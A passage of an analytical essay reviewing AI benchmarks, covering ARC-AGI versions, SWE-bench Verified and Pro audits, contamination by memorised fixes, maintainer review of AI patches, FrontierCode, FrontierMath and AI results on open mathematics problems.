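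The three proprietary models solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way. The full set of five models passed all five exercises on only 21% to 58% of puzzles. Part of the drop comes from requiring five passes, since a model with an independent 85% chance of passing each exercise would pass all five only 44% of the time. Chance also affected which puzzles a model passed. GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both.

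On 50 new handmade puzzles, the models passed all five exercises 1% to 8% of the time. These rates don't show how many of the puzzles the models could solve in the ordinary way, and most models ran on low reasoning settings. The team checked only that people could solve the new puzzles, so there is no human score on the full set of exercises. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat a correct grid as proof that a model firmly grasps the rule.

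### General progress, or the right method each time?

People who see general progress in these scores can point to the foundation's efforts to rule out other explanations. It hid the test questions, gave every puzzle a new rule and made the private ARC-AGI-3 games deliberately unlike the 25 public ones. Systems still beat each version faster than the last. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 about eleven months and ARC-AGI-3 just over five months. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

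Sceptics can point to the drop in scores between versions. In March 2026 the best models scored above 80% on ARC-AGI-2, while closely related models scored 0.2% to 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3. Very little of what they had learned from still puzzles carried over to the games. Developers then had five months to build their own practice games. The foundation keeps systems with purpose-built scaffolds off its official leaderboard, but it can't see how a company trained a closed model.

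The resets are weaker evidence than they look. The organisers want tasks that are easy for people, but they also choose tasks that current models fail, much as the builders of Humanity's Last Exam did, and this is partly why scores on a new version start near zero. The squared scoring and the loss of reasoning between moves lowered the ARC-AGI-3 scores further. The shrinking lifetimes are also imperfect evidence of faster progress, because companies now give ARC-AGI far more attention than they did in 2019.

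General progress probably explains most of the rise in the commercial models' scores, especially on the games, where there were few public examples and the hidden ones were different. Long reasoning, the main new ingredient, also improved results in fields unrelated to coloured grids. Preparation explains much more of the rise in the small competition systems' scores.

The organisers, Chollet and colleagues, call the arrival of reasoning models a profound advance, but they argue that these models, unlike people, reason well only in fields they know a lot about and where answers can be checked. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, treats knowledge and reasoning as separate because models with over 90% on many MMLU subjects scored below 20% on ARC-AGI-2. That gap was short-lived, as the best models had already passed 80% on ARC-AGI-2 by the time the survey appeared.

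The organisers see making new versions as the purpose of the benchmark. By Chollet's test, artificial general intelligence will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

ARC-AGI-3 may no longer measure intelligence as Chollet defined it in 2019. His fraction had all of a system's knowledge and practice in the denominator. The new score counts only actions within the game, so it doesn't penalize a model for having read much of the internet or for using a great deal of computation. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $20 per game, including bonuses.

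ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", the organisers' term for tasks that require new ideas. The organisers accept that AI can now work through open problems once someone has stated them formally, and they cite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Critics may reasonably question whether such a proof is possible without new ideas.

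## SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software, as judged by tests

Fixing bugs, unlike completing coloured grids, is useful outside AI research. SWE-bench, the best-known coding benchmark, uses bugs that people reported in popular software and programmers later fixed. The best score was about 2% on the original version in 2023 and about 95% on a cleaned-up version in 2026. But in February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped make the cleaned-up version, stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

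### From a bug report to a verdict

GitHub is a website where programmers store and discuss code. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and their history. Someone who finds a bug describes it in a post called an issue. A programmer then writes a patch, a set of changes to the files, and submits it as a pull request. The project's maintainers, who look after the code, decide whether to merge the patch into the software.

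*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turns this history into a benchmark of 2,294 issues that programmers had already resolved in 12 Python repositories. The agent gets the text of an issue and the code as it stood before the fix, then edits the files.

A program then runs two groups of unit tests on the result (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Tests in the first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check that the bug is gone. Tests in the second group passed before and after the fix, so they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The agent never sees the tests, and its patch has to pass all of them.

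One issue comes from SymPy, a library for algebra. A user reports that the function kernS crashes on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" because it uses a variable before giving it a value. The agent must find the function, work out how the code reaches that point without setting the variable, and fix the bug. The hidden test runs kernS on the same text and checks that the answer is 2x/(x−1). Anyone who read the issue could predict this test, and any correct repair would pass it.

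Many of the other problems require changes to several files at once. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them.

### Why 500 problems replaced 2,294

Some of the hidden tests are much less fair. In a problem from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user notices that a function ignores a setting called "copy" and asks whether they have missed something. The maintainers decided to retire the setting. The hidden test therefore checks for a warning with the exact wording they chose in a discussion the agent can't read, so a programmer who made the setting work instead would fail.

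OpenAI and the benchmark's makers asked 93 Python developers to check 1,699 of the problems. Three developers rated each problem, and a serious complaint from any of them was enough to remove it. They flagged 38.3% of the problems for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. Altogether they removed 68.3%, and nearly all the rest went into SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems released in August 2024.

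With the best open-source scaffold, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original problems and 33.2% of the Verified ones. Its score should have risen to about 50% if all the discarded problems had been impossible, so the smaller rise implies that it had solved roughly 8% of them. The filter therefore removed some workable problems too, and OpenAI calls it "overzealous". Verified also has a larger share of easy problems. Developers estimated that fewer than 10% of its problems would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. But scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, which a shift towards easier problems alone would not explain.

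### From 2% to 95%

The later scores below come from OpenAI and from a table that R&D World (2026), a trade publication, compiled from developers' own reports.

| Date | System | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | Claude 2 | Original | 2.0% |
| Aug 2024 | Best agent on the leaderboard | Original | 20% |
| Aug 2024 | GPT-4o | Verified | 33.2% |
| About Aug 2025 | Best reported | Verified | 74.9% |
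| Feb 2026 | Best reported | Verified | 80.9% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Verified | 95.5% |

Better models account for only part of the early rise in scores. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one. That is real progress for anyone who wants a bug fixed, but it didn't come from a better model. The SWE-bench website now has a separate table that compares language models using the same simple scaffold.

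### The audit of February 2026

Between August 2025 and February 2026, the best score on Verified rose by only six points. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigates whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or by the benchmark.

OpenAI ran its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and picked out the 138 problems that it didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any fault they found. They judged that 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws:

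- 35.5% had tests that demand details the issue doesn't mention. One test for the code checker Pylint imports a function called get_annotation. A patch that fixes the bug with a function of any other name fails.
- 18.8% had tests for extra work. A SymPy programmer had fixed three issues in one pull request, and the benchmark's makers gave the agent the description of only one of them. The tests cover all three.
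- 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that OpenAI chose because a strong model had trouble with them. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. Epoch AI had been confident that only 5% to 10% of Verified was flawed, but its guide, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

A model that solved every sound problem and none of those 82 would score about 84%. At 95.5%, Claude Mythos 5 failed only about 22 of the 500 problems (assuming Anthropic ran them all), so it must have passed at least 60 of the 82, which OpenAI had called extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. Perhaps OpenAI's reviewers judged the problems too harshly, or newer models are better at guessing what a project's programmers would have named a function. The models may also have memorized the answers.

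### Models that knew the fix

Some models had clearly memorized answers. OpenAI first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a new option called edit_only, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added an option with that name around version 4.1.

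OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem in the set. GPT-5 had the correct patch and up to 15 turns to get details from each model, while a separate model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three reproduced the human fix or exact wording from the issue for at least some problems. Gemini recited the key details of a fix, including the line numbers, from the problem's ID alone.

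This is good evidence that the models had trained on some of the problems. But OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 problems each model could recite, or how many points this added to its score. So the evidence does not seem to fully support OpenAI's conclusion that gains on Verified no longer reflect meaningful gains in real software work.

Contamination raises scores and overly strict tests lower them, but we can't assume the two errors cancel out. A capable model can solve a fair problem like the kernS one without having memorized anything, but on the Pylint problem, having memorized the name get_annotation may be the only reliable way to pass. Once models can solve nearly all the fair problems, the ranking depends on the unfair ones, and a model that programs better but has less contaminated training data could easily come second.

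### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and draws on both public and private repositories. OpenAI found much less contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. By June 2026 the best score on its 731 public tasks had reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier.

Later in 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 to be broken. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI ultimately estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

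The audit also found tests so lenient that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of tasks and considered 65.9% of tasks sound, so a model that passed every task in both groups would score about 75%. The best models scored 80%, so they also passed some tasks whose tests or instructions the engineers considered unfair. This is the same puzzle as on Verified, although OpenAI had found far less memorisation on Pro.

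### Asking the maintainers

Even a perfect set of tests would check only what the code does, but maintainers also care whether others can read it and whether it fits the rest of the project. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures how much this matters (a "PR" is a pull request).

METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in Verified, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the 500 problems. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. For the main analysis, METR gave the maintainers only patches that had passed the hidden tests and counted the rest as rejected.

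The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without being told which patches came from people. Their projects had merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. Reviewers evidently disagree with each other, or with their earlier decisions. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

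After this adjustment, the share of problems with an acceptable patch was on average 24 percentage points lower than the share with a patch that passed the tests. Before the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

The maintainers rejected many of the patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. They rejected others for more serious reasons, because they thought the patch broke other code or didn't properly fix the bug. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its test-passing patches also failed to fix the bug. The main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

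The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, while human programmers usually revise a patch after comments. It also favored them in one respect, because METR told the maintainers to ignore the absence of new tests, which a good pull request normally includes. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems and does not claim that the models were incapable of mergeable work.

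METR counted every patch that failed the hidden tests as unacceptable, which may have widened the gap. It checked 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one of the issues. But it hadn't chosen the patches at random, and OpenAI's audit suggests that wrongly rejected patches may be more common. The study is better than METR's earlier one, which covered 18 larger tasks and one model and relied on METR's own staff as reviewers.

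It is less clear whether the gap was growing. The adjusted acceptance rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the difference was only weakly significant. The difference shrank to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, when METR counted only models that were the best available when released.

### A patch that works and would be refused

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainers' decision. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the C++ project jsonschema.

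The program prints warnings in many places. The task is to write a helper function, LOG_WARNING, that adds "warning:" to a message and sends it to standard error, the channel programs use for problems. The agent must then use the helper for every warning in the code. Some warnings run over several lines. A maintainer would send the whole message through the helper, but Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through it and wrote the other lines directly to standard error.

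The user sees the same text either way, so no test of the program's output could distinguish the two versions. But if someone later changes LOG_WARNING to save warnings in a file, the first line of each long warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. The project's maintainer had required proper use of the helper before merging, so Opus 4.8's patch scores zero.

A patch that fails the tests scores zero, even if a colleague could fix it in a few minutes. Zero is the right score for measuring whether the maintainer could merge the patch unchanged, but it understates how much work the model saved.

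### When the standard is "would be merged"

More than 20 maintainers wrote FrontierCode's tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They divided their requirements into blockers, which would stop a merge, and less important ones, such as readability. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero, and otherwise its score is a weighted share of the requirements it meets.

Some of the checks are ordinary unit tests, but others have no counterpart in SWE-bench:

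- The grader runs the agent's own new tests on the original, faulty code. They should fail there, because a test that passes on broken code hasn't caught the bug.
- It checks that the patch leaves unrelated files alone.
- If a correct patch uses different function names from the model answer, a language model adapts the tests to fit. This would rescue many solutions to problems like the Pylint one.
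- A language model judges the code's style against the maintainer's written instructions.

Scores on FrontierCode were far lower than on SWE-bench. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro and 29.3% on FrontierCode. The stricter standard explains only part of the drop, because the FrontierCode figure appears to be for Diamond, the 50 hardest of the first version's 150 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on Diamond and 51.8% on all 150, compared with 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro.

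Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1, and it has 43% more blockers. Many of the new requirements concern thoroughness. For instance, if an issue describes a bug in one part of the code and a similar part nearby has the same bug, the agent should find and fix both.

The table combines Cognition's results with those in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

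| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

Version 2.0 separates the models much more than version 1.1 did, with Opus 5.5's lead over Kimi K3 growing from 10 points to 28. The top scores also depend on how long the models are allowed to work. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Carbon ran at medium effort and Fable 5.2 at its second-highest setting. At the highest setting, Fable cost $44.70 per task and did slightly worse. At a lower setting, it cost $6.72 and nearly matched the score that Opus 5.5 reached for $12.82.

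Fable 5.2's score of 49.1% isn't the share of its patches that maintainers would merge. A patch that fails a blocker gets nothing, while one that clears them all can still lose points for style, so the share that clears them must be at least 49.1% and is probably higher. Cognition hasn't published a score for skilled programmers, who might fall well short of 100%, since METR's maintainers refused a third of the human patches their own projects had once merged. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project originally accepted, often because reviewers had found mistakes in the accepted code.

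Outsiders can't easily check any of this because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in what the benchmark rewards. In *FrontierCode 1.1*, Epoch AI rates version 1.1 "Not enough info".

### Useful agents, unfinished work

As SWE-bench scores rose, coding agents went from a curiosity to a normal part of programming. When Cognition built Devin in early 2024, the basic mechanics of an agent "barely held together", according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026). By July 2026, Cognition's head of research was willing to leave Claude Fable 5 working overnight. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to make a change throughout 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. These accounts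 come from companies with products to sell, but a benchmark on which scores rose from 2% to 95% would look like a much worse measure if programmers had found no use for the agents.

The timing alone can't show that SWE-bench measured the right thing, because scores on almost every AI benchmark rose in those years. The private tasks in FrontierCode are better evidence. Fable 5.2 beat Fable 5.1 on them by almost 17 points. Both models may have seen the public code behind the tasks, but neither could have memorised Cognition's grading criteria. So most of the rise on SWE-bench was probably real improvement at fixing software, with memorised fixes mattering more near the top of the scale.

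The scores were a poor guide to how much finished work an agent would produce. In early 2025 the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in Verified, yet METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI than without it. METR thinks the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers makes that result slightly less surprising. Reading, correcting and sometimes discarding an agent's patch can easily use up the time it was supposed to save.

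Cognition has an incentive to praise coding agents, but it says that the work is "far from solved". It finds that models struggle to work out what a user wants, respect unwritten constraints and foresee the long-term effects of a change. Hidden unit tests rarely check for these things, but they are much easier to use in reinforcement learning than a maintainer's review. Models may therefore have had far more practice at passing tests than at writing code a maintainer would want to keep.

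## Mathematics: from benchmark problems to open research problems

A correct proof settles its question even if it is clumsy, whereas a software patch can pass every hidden test and still be one that no maintainer wants. Mathematicians also keep long lists of unsolved problems, so we can compare rising test scores with results that nobody knew beforehand.

### From 7% to 50% in a year

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted scores on several AI benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than those in GSM8K. The best model at the time scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 30, 2022, and about 52% by 2025. On June 30, 2022, Google published a score of 50.3%.

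The forecast looks a little better once we account for the S-curve, though it was still badly wrong. The score rose by 43 points instead of the predicted 6, about seven times as much, but on the ability scale the rise was just under four times as large as predicted. The forecasters also underestimated MMLU, where the score reached 68% instead of the predicted 57%. They weren't too cautious about everything, though. Their forecast for a video-recognition test was only about two points too low, and progress on recognising deliberately altered images was slower than they expected.

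They might have done better by asking how quickly scores usually rise on a new benchmark. A reader suggested this in a comment on *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt's review of the contest, citing Lambada, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Famous benchmarks are a biased sample, so such forecasts could easily be too high. Steinhardt's own predictions for June 2023 held up well. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th.

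### FrontierMath and the company that paid for it

Epoch AI released a much harder test, FrontierMath, in November 2024. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its hundreds of problems, nearly all of which are private. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Problems in Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and those in Tier 4 are research-level.

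The model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number. Nobody grades the reasoning. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* describes an odd consequence of this in early 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 32% of the problems with Python, yet as far as the essay's author knew, it couldn't solve a single recent problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have to write proofs. Later that year, Google submitted a model's solutions to the Olympiad's own judges, who gave them a gold-medal score.

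No model reached 2% on FrontierMath at launch. A month later, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%, and Epoch AI disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known about the company's role. Critics had good reason to object, since a company can use such access to tune a model even without training it on the questions.

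Later results suggest that this access did little to raise the scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI has 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and that Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the withheld problems (25%) and three of the others (11%). Memorisation would produce the opposite pattern, though eight solved problems is a small sample. Anthropic's scores are better evidence because it has no such access. In June 2026, its Claude Fable 5 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 13 points on Tier 4.

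| Date | Model | Problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | Best model at launch | Original set | under 2% |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro, one run | Tier 4, original | 13% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4, original | 31% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Tiers 1–3, corrected | 87% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Tier 4, corrected | 88% |
| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Tier 4 | 98% |

The June scores come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and the last score comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

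The table's "corrected" label refers to Epoch AI's June 2026 revision, which fixed 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12 more, 42% of the total, even though the problems had been vetted. The revision raised the highest achievable score, but it can't explain the full rise in scores. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15 of 48 Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. Even if the corrections had given GPT-5.2 Pro 12 more correct answers, it would have solved 27 of the remaining 41 problems, or 66%, well short of 88%.

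### Questions without an answer key

Epoch AI next released *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a collection of unsolved research problems, each with a program that can check a proposed solution. The collection started with 14 problems in early 2026 and had 50 by the end of July.

One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid with 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with +1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A computer can check a proposed solution almost instantly by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. But there are 2 to the power of 446,224 ways to fill the grid, far too many to try them all.

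Working mathematicians proposed the problems. Unlike the builders of Humanity's Last Exam, Epoch AI didn't select them for being hard for AI. Editors sort them into four levels, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". The contributors guessed that the mathematician best suited to each problem would need from a few weeks to ten years of full-time work for an even chance of solving it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that the programs could accept, so a perfect score is probably impossible. Epoch AI retires a problem once someone solves it, so there is no percentage score.

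At first, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think showed little promise. They sometimes identified a problem as open and stopped working on it. The first AI solution settled a conjecture that the mathematician Will Brian and a colleague had published in 2019 and failed to prove. Epoch AI later removed the problem, judging in hindsight that it wasn't notable enough. That judgement may be right, but Epoch AI had rated the problems in advance partly to avoid changing its standards after a success.

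It can also be hard to decide who solved a problem. In August a team of three people and Claude found the Hadamard matrix, and Epoch AI provisionally credited AI. That month another team solved a famous problem about the symmetries of polynomials, and one member said nobody could clearly separate the human and AI contributions. Epoch AI credited the humans, then in September introduced a "human + AI" label for cases where AI was essential but didn't work alone.

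### What AI proved and disproved in 2026

Many of the year's results come with proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can check every step. A reader still has to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the original problem, but this usually takes far less work than checking the proof.

The **unit distance conjecture** is about how many pairs of dots on a flat sheet of paper can be exactly one centimetre apart. If 100 dots form a 10 by 10 grid with one centimetre between neighbours, there are 180 such pairs, and a dot in the middle is one centimetre from four others. On a large grid with a fifth of a centimetre between neighbours, a dot in the middle is one centimetre from 12 others. Four of them are five steps away along its row or column. The other eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, because a right-angled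 triangle with short sides of 3 and 4 has a long side of 5.

Larger grids allow spacings that give each dot even more partners, but this number grows extremely slowly. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs among *n* dots eventually stays below n^(1+δ). In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding an infinite family of arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for one fixed δ. Nobody would find these arrangements by chance while sketching. If δ were 0.01, for illustration, n^(1+δ) would reach ten pairs per dot only at 10^100 dots.

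The Decoder reported in May that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Others later translated it into Lean. The written proof is 18 pages long, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the Lean version is 1.2 million lines long, mainly because the proof relies on a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked.

vzocca points out in *A Discovery by Accident?* that Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, had listed the problem a month earlier as an example of a truly hard open question. The model was general-purpose, and OpenAI was trying it on a collection of Erdős problems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Experts who spoke to Scientific American for *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* were impressed, but several thought that a proof that Erdős was right would have been richer,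 since it would probably have needed new ideas, whereas the model used known tools.

**The invariant subspace problem.** When a globe spins, a point on its axis stays on the axis, and a point in the plane of the equator stays in that plane. The axis and the plane are invariant subspaces, which are flat pieces of space through the centre that a transformation maps into themselves. Any transformation of three-dimensional space that keeps the centre fixed and stretches, turns or shears space without bending it has at least one such line or plane.

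The problem asks whether the same is true in Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional setting of quantum mechanics. The transformation must be bounded, meaning that there is a limit to how many times longer it can make anything. The invariant piece has to be larger than the centre point and smaller than the whole space. (It must also be closed, so that it includes every point its own points approach.)

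On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs a transformation with no such piece, so the answer is no. An internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, according to the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*. A formal version also passed computer proof checkers.

Three other results would each have been the mathematical event of an ordinary year:

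- The Riemann hypothesis, proved with AI in November, concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. It places the important zeros of a certain function on the centre line of a strip. In October an OpenAI model had already ruled out the outer quarter of the strip, in a proof that Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, describe as 199 pages long and checked in Lean.
- OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in November, with a proof that Lean accepted. The conjecture was that a fairly short path of edges connects any two corners of a many-dimensional solid with flat faces.
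- In December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and proved the main result in Lean. There are four-dimensional shapes that can be deformed into an ordinary sphere, but never smoothly. Epoch AI had included a problem amounting to this in its open-problems benchmark.

### Counting the failures

If a company tries thousands of problems and announces only those it solves, outsiders can't tell how good its model is. The mathematician Terence Tao raised this objection at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians: "Successes are announced and failures are not." In August OpenAI published ten results on long-open problems, all with Lean proofs, and put the cost at under $2,000 each. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

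Some success rates on open problems are now public. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a set of 68 open conjectures that Bloom picked as the most interesting and difficult of those left on his website. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and has to prove or disprove it in Lean. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, while Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 resolved none.

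Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts and larger budgets, spending over $220,000 in total, and it resolved five conjectures. One is an Erdős problem from 1931 about sets such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which every selection of numbers has a different total. It asks how small the largest number in such a set can be. The choice of problem seems to have mattered more than luck. The model resolved two of the conjectures in all ten of its attempts on them, and failed in all 172 attempts on 56 others.

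OpenAI published a much larger collection in October. Leech and colleagues report that the company gave an internal model about 4,000 open problems and released papers on 372 of them. By OpenAI's own count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the 4,000. Complete Lean proofs covered 42% of the 372, or about 4% of the 4,000. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days.

| Problems | Tried | Solved | Rate |
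|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős statements, earlier proof-search agent | 353 | 9 | 3% |
| First Proof, first round | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| First Proof, second round, best of four systems on each problem | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI's October release, full solutions | about 4,000 | about 234 | 6% |

The rates vary mostly because the problems differ. First Proof uses questions that mathematicians have recently answered in their own work but haven't published, so all of them have fairly short proofs. The FrontierMath Erdős rate also underestimates mathematical ability, because a model may find a proof but not finish translating it into Lean before its budget runs out. By 29 October, people and AI systems had resolved 17 of the 68 conjectures, many of them in OpenAI's release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

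The objection is strong against anyone who expects a model to solve any open problem they give it. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. If the failed attempts took equally long, including them raises the average to about 32 hours for each of the 372 results. But unreported failures don't make a correct proof wrong, and solving 6% of a list of 4,000 open problems would be an extraordinary achievement for a mathematician.

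### What memorisation can't explain

Mathematics scores can't have risen only because developers prepared their models for the tests, since the same kinds of model solved some of the best-known problems with no published answer. Benchmark scores and research results also improved at about the same time. When GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% on Tier 4, it made no progress on the first open problems. A few months later, OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, shortly before Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4.

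The argument works only if the problem has not already been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved several Erdős problems, then deleted the post. The model had found published solutions that Bloom's website had missed. Much of AI's early help with Erdős problems consisted of finding such solutions. A forgotten solution is far less likely for the unit distance conjecture, which specialists had studied for decades.

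In July 2026 Epoch AI noted that even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques rather than developing new theory. Much good human research does the same, and combining known methods in a new way is different from recalling a memorised answer. AI was also good at more than finding counterexamples, which made up 21% of the results in OpenAI's October release.

Proofs by some models do not validate any particular benchmark score. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, for example, still recited most of GSM8K. High scores can also be misleading about research ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, where every problem has a known answer, but 3% on Bloom's conjectures, where it had a limited budget and the added difficulty of working in Lean. Both tests also give the model the question. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statement he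 needs is often much harder than proving it.

Even so, many mathematicians have started to use AI. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that they acknowledged using it in 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and credited it with a substantial part of the research in 6%.

It is much less clear how far this progress carries over to other fields. In September GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks but was behind Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. Most fields also have no tool like Lean, which can reject a bad argument immediately, during training or afterwards. The Sociable reports that in the first round of First Proof, AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but experts found that only two were correct. A business plan or legal strategy with a similar hidden mistake might take years to fail.

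## GDPval and the Remote Labor Index: two tests drawn from paid work

In most paid work, someone has to decide whether the finished quote, report or video is good enough. Two benchmarks released in autumn 2025 are built around this kind of decision. OpenAI released GDPval, named after gross domestic product, and the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which had also made Humanity's Last Exam, released the Remote Labor Index. Both are meant to represent paid work, but *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026), put the best scores in February 2026 at 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index.

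### GDPval: choosing between two documents

To build GDPval, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, they identified the occupations with the highest total earnings and kept those whose tasks are at least 60% digital. The resulting 44 occupations, which include lawyers, nurses and journalists, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

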